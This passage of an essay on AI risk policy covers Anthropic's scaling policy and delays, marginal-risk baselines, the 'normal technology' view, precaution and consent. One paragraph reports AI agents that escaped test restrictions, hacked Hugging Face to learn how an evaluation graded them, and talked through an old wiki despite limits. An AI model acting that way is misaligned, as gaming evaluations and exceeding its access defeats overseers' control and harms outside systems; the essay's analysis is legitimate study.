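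Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier approach on the grounds that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

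Anthropic also gave practical reasons in its announcement. It had found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

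The new policy has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its rivals, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Whether it promises to delay now depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
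| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| It has no clear lead, and at least one competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

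The last row is missing from Anthropic's own table, but it follows from the others and is probably the most likely case. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second row requires every competitor to be careful, so it no longer applies if even one is reckless.

A model originally counted as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the same reasoning about rivals but redefines the threshold. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's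 models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If METR measured progress as the policy defines it, these commitments may soon apply.

Anthropic restricts its own use of the marginal argument. If the risk from the whole industry is high and the company goes ahead partly because its rivals are just as dangerous, it must publish how its models compare with theirs, what good its continued work would do, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve. The company also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. These rules would make it harder to use the argument quietly, but none sets a level of risk above which the company can no longer rely on it.

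### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's most recent actions go further than its promises. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them can run it. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay had helped Anthropic move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Over 100 more technical staff are moving to safety and security, according to Parekh.

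The company also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to research how to make future models more capable, though safety and security researchers can use it right away. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. That is at least 46 days longer, which suggests he thinks a company can't wait that long unless its rivals have to as well. He calls the voluntary steps experiments, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

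Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Lifland's group modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei, however, considers six weeks "very substantial" when the leading companies are so close together. By the marginal test, he may be right not to delay longer, since a much longer delay could erase the company's lead.

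### Choosing the baseline

In their review of open problems in AI risk management, Ziosi and colleagues object that developers measure marginal risk against different baselines. A model might add a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI, a little compared with the models already available, and none compared with the models rivals will release next month. A developer that can choose its baseline can usually find one that makes its model look safe.

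Company policies use different baselines for this comparison. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announced the change and stayed more protective than that developer. The baseline was an existing system. Anthropic compares the risks of its models with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which leaves more room for judgement because someone has to decide which risks are unavoidable.

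Their other objection is that the baseline rises with the industry, so the test permits more and more risk. Suppose that total risk starts at 1%, and every developer may release a model that adds no more than a tenth to the risk already there. After 24 releases the total is

1% × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8%

although every release passed. A stricter test, which allowed a release only if it lowered the total, would avoid this problem as long as developers estimated the baseline correctly. But part of the baseline may be their own doing. If a company's last release made its rivals hurry, the company can then point to the hurrying rivals as the reason for its next release.

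### Whether the argument excuses everyone

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center's specific charges include dropping the unilateral pause commitments in February and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

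*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include MIRI president Nate Soares and the founder of PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. So the signatories agree that Anthropic's justification is bad, but not on which test should replace it.

In September, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether Amodei's company should set the pace, since it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but took this as a reason to doubt that the industry should police itself.

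Amodei had already answered a similar challenge in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked why anyone should trust Anthropic after it had secretly circulated draft legislation. He replied that the strategy had always been a race to the top, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). In his November essay, published 12 days after the statement, he admits to "many mistakes" but argues that the company's record supports the strategy, since it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic defends dropping the commitments with the argument in its policy that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe.

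That answer doesn't, in principle, excuse every company that joins the race, because a company that is no safer than its rivals fails the marginal test. But almost any company can believe it passes. Suppose one developer exists, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and three more consider joining. Each thinks it would be five percentage points safer than the others, and each adds one point by speeding up the race. If all competitors have an equal chance of winning, the newcomers expect to remove 2.5, 1.7 and 1.25 points in turn, always more than the one point they add, so all three join. If none of them is actually safer, the risk rises to 23%.

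The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a different worry in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that works on them offers him a job, and if he refuses, a more zealous researcher will take it. George would probably slow the work by accepting, but Williams thought that deciding on this basis ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does. Anthropic's position is harder to defend than George's in one respect, because George would fill a job that someone was going to fill anyway, whereas a new AI company adds a competitor.

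Embedded evaluators could help with part of this problem. METR's staff can check how careful Anthropic is, and if other companies also let evaluators in, outsiders could compare the companies and get a better estimate of R − r. It would still be hard to estimate how fast the other companies would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

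## The view that catastrophe should not be the main test

The four tests differ on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, but all make catastrophe central. Some critics think this is a mistake. One group expects AI to spread slowly through society and thinks restricting it to prevent catastrophe would do more harm than good, which is a reason to reject the tests altogether. Two other objections are that no clear line separates catastrophes from other harms and that a catastrophe could build up gradually. These are mostly reasons to widen the tests.

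### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for rejecting catastrophe as the main test. They use "normal" to mean that AI will transform society over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

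"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes AI methods, such as a better language model, from the products companies build with them and people's use of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but building products and adopting them takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how people worked. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

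Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was little help in finding cases doctors hadn't yet noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep AI away from important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that took instructions too literally would fail long before anyone gave it much power.

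Their argument is meant to hold however fast AI methods improve, because they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. The rapid advances of 2026 therefore don't refute it by themselves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, starting with slow adoption, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities. After such a jump, the history of electricity might be a poor guide, because AI could do much of the reorganising that took factory owners decades.

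### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download.

Phishing illustrates why they prefer resilience. A model asked for a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for marketing or fraud. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message. They would guard against biological weapons by restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, which would also hinder a terrorist who never used AI.

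They argue that nonproliferation can weaken these defences. Defenders would lose tools for finding flaws in their own systems, while determined attackers could train their own. Fewer researchers could study the best models. If most software relied on a few models, a flaw in one could expose everything built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows once let worms spread between computers. A society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model or training became cheap.

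These arguments don't require anyone to give up the catastrophe test. If restrictions make catastrophe more likely, people who care only about avoiding it should oppose them too. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their policies may be right because the West shouldn't slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the test mainly over priorities. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They also don't want governments to weigh expected costs and benefits, partly because they think the probabilities have no sound basis. They would choose policies that people with very different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Early-warning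 systems and whistleblower protection would easily qualify.

Some of their own proposals fit that standard less well. They admit that open models and more competition would help if AI is normal, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so governments might realize they need to change course too late to do so.

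### The argument in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". In their view, the danger depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and they accept that it could upset that balance and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

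Some who hold this view are optimistic because of the history of computer security. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws, and although anyone can download them, defenders have made good use of them. In the internet's early years, teenagers brought down leading shopping sites, and worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Society recovered and built better defences, but that is weak evidence about harms from which it couldn't recover.

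Narayanan and Kapoor still expect restrictions to gain little time, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A few months could be valuable if defenders used them well, and they accept that voluntary tests before release could help defenders do that. They worry more about measures that act on predicted harm, burden companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypass the normal process of making laws. They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

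They also admit that resilience needs governments to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many agencies, and that the American government's record on this has been "underwhelming". Barnett and Scher's ratings for a halt had a similar weakness, because they assumed that someone had managed to carry it out. A fair comparison would set the resilience governments are likely to fund against the restrictions they are likely to enforce.

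*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes those of summer 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository. Many AI safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground between the AI safety community and cybersecurity experts.

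The incidents fit the normal-technology view in that the problems appeared early enough for people to respond. But they count against the claim that risks come mainly from deployment, because the agents attacked outside systems during OpenAI's tests, without any business having to adopt them first. If development itself is dangerous, slow adoption is much less reassuring.

### The cost of too much regulation

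Broad restrictions can also deprive people of benefits beyond the extra years of life that Bostrom considers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear power, which never reached its potential in many countries after a backlash over safety. Rules can also be too crude. If a government classed all AI in insurance as high-risk, software that reads scanned forms might face the same requirements as software that rejects claims. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose regulation in general. They say, for example, that an American law of 2000 helped online commerce by recognising electronic signatures. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

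Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restrictions will outlast the reasons for them. AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so they fear a permanent expansion of government power over what people may build and publish. They point out that terrorism with dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance. In their other main example, however, the restrictions didn't last. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way into private messages and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

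Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, thinks people around her worry far too much about over-regulating AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident, which she puts in the same category as over-regulation. She also thinks that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. She compares worrying about this to being on fire and not wanting the flames put out in case you can never get warm again.

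Suppose restrictions would reduce the value of the future by 2%, whether or not they proved necessary, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. The restrictions would then be worth having if they lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, Grace is probably right that a little too much regulation is a minor worry.

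Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because they doubt there is much risk for restrictions to remove. They also think the wrong restrictions would add to the risk. Grace's reply works well against the fear of delay but less well against this second point, since a rule that left hospitals without defensive tools would add to the risk as well as slow AI down.

### Where catastrophe begins

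People can take AI's dangers seriously and still object to treating catastrophe as separate from other harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and economic harm. They reject what they call the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field mainly or entirely to catastrophes from future systems.

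The first argument for this view is that large and small harms often have the same causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar problems. Researchers already study how AI distorts elections, for example, and the permanent loss of democracy would be an extreme result of the same process.

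They also argue on practical grounds that if catastrophe automatically comes first, funders and governments may neglect people who know how to reduce other harms, even when their work would do more good. Researchers can also learn more from existing systems than from future ones, and some of what they learn may help prevent catastrophes. A narrow definition of safety could even let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

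The last point resembles the more cynical charge that AI companies talk about extinction to distract the public from harms such as plagiarism. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites Grace's 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't answer Harding and Kirk-Giannini, because a company could benefit from a narrow definition of safety without having planned to.

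Harding and Kirk-Giannini write about how to define a research field, but their argument also applies to choosing between strategies. A screening test would reject a strategy with slightly too much catastrophic risk before anyone considered how the strategy affected discrimination or poverty. That seems hard to defend if the threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion, because an accident that injures 49 people is hardly different in kind from one that injures 51. A threshold at extinction is less arbitrary, since humanity can't recover from it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what else could be "similarly bad". The usual answer is a permanent dystopia, but it is much harder to say where that begins. Benthall also thinks that much more mundane harms are far more likely.

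Harding and Kirk-Giannini would keep giving priority to work on catastrophe if it turned out to reduce harm the most, but they suspect it wouldn't. They don't calculate this, and a calculation could easily show otherwise. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 would save an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive. Their objection therefore replaces a screen for catastrophe with a weighing of all harms, but catastrophe might still decide most of the results.

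### Catastrophe by degrees

A test for sudden disasters could also miss a catastrophe that arrives slowly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, people could lose their influence step by step, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order.

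California's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude much of this, because it covers only harm from a single incident. If a model contributed to 1,000 separate incidents that each killed 40 people, 40,000 people would die, but no incident would reach the threshold. A gradual loss of influence might not involve any incidents.

Supporters of a catastrophe test can answer this objection by defining catastrophe by its outcome, however slowly it arrives. The usual definition of existential catastrophe, a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, already allows for a gradual loss, and Barnett and Scher's category of lock-in could include one too. The wider definition would be harder to apply because tests of a single model wouldn't detect a gradual loss. Somebody would have to track trends across society, such as how much of people's income still comes from work and how many important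 decisions they still make themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about slow damage to society but think it is unlikely to be existential. If they are right, most of that damage would be serious but reversible, and a test for existential catastrophe would leave it out.

The wider definition could also change how the strategies compare. A halt looked safest in Barnett and Scher's table, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using existing models. If those models are already good enough to replace many workers and officials, people could continue to lose influence throughout the halt.

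## Is catastrophe a limit or a very large cost?

If catastrophe is a cost, a large enough benefit can outweigh the risk of it, whereas no benefit can justify going past a limit. Philosophers and legal scholars have defended limits mainly by appealing to irreversibility, precaution, future generations and consent. They have to show that weighing risks against benefits would lead people to make wrong decisions even if they gave catastrophe a huge negative value, because people who favor weighing can already agree that a catastrophe would be terrible.

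### Irreversibility

The first argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Large gambles are reasonable only if people can learn from their losses, or can expect good and bad luck to even out over many tries.
2. After an existential catastrophe, nobody can learn from the loss or try again.
3. People therefore shouldn't take a substantial risk of existential catastrophe, even for a large expected gain.

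The second premise is true almost by definition. To see the appeal of the first, imagine a bet that doubles a gambler's fortune nine times out of ten and otherwise wipes it out. Each bet raises the expected fortune by 80%, so after 20 bets the average is about 127,000 times the original stake. But 88% of gamblers would have lost everything by then, and the average would come entirely from the other 12%. Humanity has only one history, so it can't receive the average of many.

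This is a good reason not to judge a strategy by its expected effect on wealth. It is a weaker reason for a limit, because someone who weighs catastrophe against benefits can also refuse the bet if they think a doubled fortune is less than twice as good. Irreversibility alone also can't explain why a small risk should be unacceptable. Death is irreversible, yet people accept a small risk of it whenever they drive.

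The legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws a different conclusion from irreversibility. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or likely it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 10% chance of doing irreversible harm of 500. Building it now has an expected value of 90 − 50 = 40. If waiting a year loses 5 but reveals whether the system is safe, people can build it only if it is, which raises the expected value to 90 − 5 = 85. Waiting is better than building now as long as it loses less than 50. If people could easily undo the harm, they could build the system at once and learn whether it is safe by trying it.

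Barnett and Scher's off switch is an option in this sense. But people can decide that keeping an option open isn't worth what they give up for it, so Sunstein's principle gives irreversible harm extra weight without making it a limit. Caution can have irreversible results too. A halt could end in permanent rule by whoever enforces it, and people could die waiting for better medicine.

### Precaution and the worst case

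The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the idea behind precaution as "better safe than sorry". It gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls such versions "literally paralyzing", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, if people had to prove that an AI strategy couldn't cause a catastrophe before they adopted it, they couldn't race, but they couldn't halt either, because a halt might lead to war or lock-in.

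The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In his example, option A leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than being shot.

That would be a silly choice if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million and B nearly always brought the slap. Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets them out:

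- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people choosing care very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin would secure;
- the rejected options could have results that people can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. If all these conditions hold, precaution can't rule out every option, because it applies only to the one whose worst case is worse.

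AI meets the condition about unacceptable results if the catastrophe is extinction, though not if it is $1 billion of damage. The condition about probabilities is harder to judge. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. But he also thinks complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often put bounds on a probability, and maximin is too demanding if they know the risk is low, say between 0.02% and 0.05%. The estimates of AI catastrophe quoted earlier run from below 0.01% to 25%, a range so wide that it is closer to ignorance than to narrow bounds.

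Supporters of a screening test can't rely on both Gardiner's principle and the experts' estimates, because the principle applies only when people have no probability they can trust. Scher and colleagues' appeal to the experts' 10% depends on having one.

The condition about gains is the most doubtful. Gardiner thought climate policy met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees even about climate, and says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". If superintelligence could give people centuries of extra life, as Bostrom's 2026 models suppose, almost everyone would care more than a little about that gain.

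Supporters of a halt could reply that it only postpones the gains, and that people could keep using existing models. They could also argue, with Growiec and Prettner, that extra wealth matters less and less. These replies work fairly well for a delay of a few years and for humanity as a whole, but they don't work for someone who will die during the delay, and they get weaker if the halt lasts for decades.

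A more basic problem with maximin here is that the safer strategy may not have a better worst case. In the earlier worked example, racing, pacing and the halt could all end in catastrophe, so maximin ranks them equally. To prefer the halt, people have to compare probabilities, which the first condition assumes they can't do. Gardiner could break the tie by calling the halt's 2% risk unrealistic and racing's 20% risk realistic, but he would then be relying on a probability limit.

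Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that the objection assumes people know the probabilities. When they don't, he would ask how much worse one worst case is than another, and what people would give up to avoid it. Suppose one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first, but that makes sense only if the step from −5 to −6 matters a great deal, for instance because lives depend on it.

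He also imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 hazards, each with an unknown chance of catastrophe, and as many others with known chances of serious harm. If it spends whatever it takes on the first group, it might have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad outcome that is 90% likely. So maximin would need a budget, and setting one requires weighing the possible catastrophes against other harms.

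In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) calls for special precautions against worst cases and gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. The first two are reasons to correct mistakes in how people weigh catastrophe, so they support treating it as a heavier cost more than as a limit. In his 2024 article, Sunstein still thinks strong measures are reasonable when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

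*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner on different grounds. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. If precaution is a collection of such practices, it might support inspections, slower training and better containment for AI without supporting any single limit.

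### Future generations

The third argument depends on how many people might live in the future:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
2. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of that value.
3. Almost nothing else that people do now would make as large a difference to it.
4. Anyone who cares equally about people in all periods should therefore give priority to reducing existential risk.

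In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than speed. If humanity could settle other galaxies, each year of delay would lose an enormous number of potential lives, but a catastrophe would lose all the lives possible over billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom's 2026 models leave out these future people.

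In 2013 he estimated the value of reducing existential risk. If Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives, then lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). He also named his rule of thumb "maxipok", under which people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

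Maxipok ranks strategies by their risk of catastrophe, while a limit excludes those above a set risk, though people sometimes treat the two as the same. In the worked example, a 10% ceiling led to pacing, but maxipok favours the halt, which has the lowest risk at 2%. It would prefer a strategy with a 1.9% risk to the halt, even if that strategy lost nearly all the benefits. However, maxipok always leaves a strategy to choose, whereas a low enough ceiling excludes every one.

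The philosopher David Thorstad thinks calculations like Bostrom's exaggerate the value of reducing risk. In the podcast interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he discusses two mistakes: confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, and ignoring background risk, the danger that remains from everything else. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century has to be below about two in a million. Preventing one catastrophe this century wouldn't bring the average that low.

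His paper "High Risk, Low Reward" makes the point with a simple model. Let every century that humanity survives be worth v, and let each century carry the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%. Now suppose people remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. The value rises to 5v in the first case and 1,000v in the second. The gain is one century's worth both times, so a pessimist about risk has no more to gain from this than an optimist.

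The gain becomes astronomical only if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk raises the expected value of the future from 800 to 1,000 times the value of one century. Some people expect AI to produce this pattern, because a well-aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from all other dangers. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a "time of perils" is poor. His model undermines the claim that existential risk outweighs every other concern, but even if he is right, one century of human life is worth a great deal, and a 10% risk of extinction would still be terrible.

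MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, accept that the far future matters most and attack maxipok on its own ground. They imagine that terrorists could soon use bioweapons to kill everyone, and that the risk this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk but would be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5% worse for ever. They separate the effect of any action into two parts:

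(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Suppose a world government would raise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe from 0.99 to 1, but lower the average value of a future without one from 100 to 95. The greater safety adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected value of the future, and the lower value subtracts 1 × 5 = 5. Maxipok recommends the world government anyway, because it counts only the gain in safety.

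A halt could raise the same problem. If it reduced existential risk from 20% to 2%, it would be worthwhile unless it permanently made the future more than about 18% worse. If it reduced the risk only to 19%, making the future a little over 1% worse would be enough to cancel the benefit.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe this and reject them all:

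- **Convergence:** any fairly good civilisation might eventually work out what is best and do it. But a permanent dictator could learn what is best and not care.
- **A ceiling on value:** a happy, peaceful Earth might already be nearly as good as a future can be. But there seems to be no similar floor on how bad things can get, so bad futures could still differ enormously.
- **Extreme differences:** the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than the rest, which would make most futures nearly worthless by comparison. But different groups could divide up space, and the value of the future would then depend on how much of it went to those with good values.

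Defenders of maxipok could also say that everything short of extinction fades with time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking that its goals hadn't changed. They think such a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. If they are right, some of what matters most for the future would last forever without being bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

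A commenter on *Against Maxipok* complained that this criticism conflates a strong claim, which may be false, with a heuristic, which may still be useful. The complaint is fair because Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. A ceiling on risk also avoids some of the criticism. In the world government case, a 2% ceiling would allow both options, so people could choose the better one. A 0.5% ceiling would require the world government, just as maxipok does.

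### Consent to the risk

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The phrase relies on an argument about consent. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement. Companies that build superintelligence expose everyone to such a risk, and hardly anyone has agreed. The companies are therefore acting wrongly, even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

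This is probably the best argument for a limit, because it explains why benefits might not be enough to justify a risk. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would probably do them good. But the first premise can't cover every risk of death. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, and every airline endangers the people under its flight paths. If everyone at risk had to agree, nobody could drive or fly. The premise is plausible only for risks above some level, so the argument supports a limit but can't establish what that limit should be.

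The limit would also be conditional, because people could lift it by agreeing to the risk. Häggström would settle for the consent of a solid majority. A majority can't consent for everyone else the way a patient consents to surgery, and future generations can't consent at all. But democracies do impose risks on minorities through laws that voters can later change. Companies don't have that authority. Stelling and colleagues checked whether developers had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators on how much risk to tolerate, and found no evidence of either for at least one developer.

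People who are dying could object that they never consented to a halt to AI development. Supporters of a halt can answer that failing to give someone a treatment that doesn't exist yet is different from exposing them to a new danger. I expect that distinction to matter more for a company than for a government, because a government has a duty to protect its citizens from disease as well as from AI.

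Surveys give only a rough idea of how much risk the public would accept. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports the survey closest to this question, in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. An extinction risk with the same expected deaths would be about one in 53 million a year, roughly twice the highest risk in Russell's range. But few respondents can have been thinking of extinction, and the comparison leaves out what they would give up for that level of safety.

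American pollsters have asked about policy instead. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

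MacAskill and Assadi report that people in their informal polls generally refused a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Under Bostrom's simplest model, that gamble is easily worth taking. Informal polls are weak evidence, and the respondents may just have been afraid of dying, but a fear of dying is also a reason to withhold consent. None of these questions measures what chance of catastrophe people would accept for a given benefit, so a regulator can't use the answers to set a limit.

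### Sharp lines and tiny probabilities

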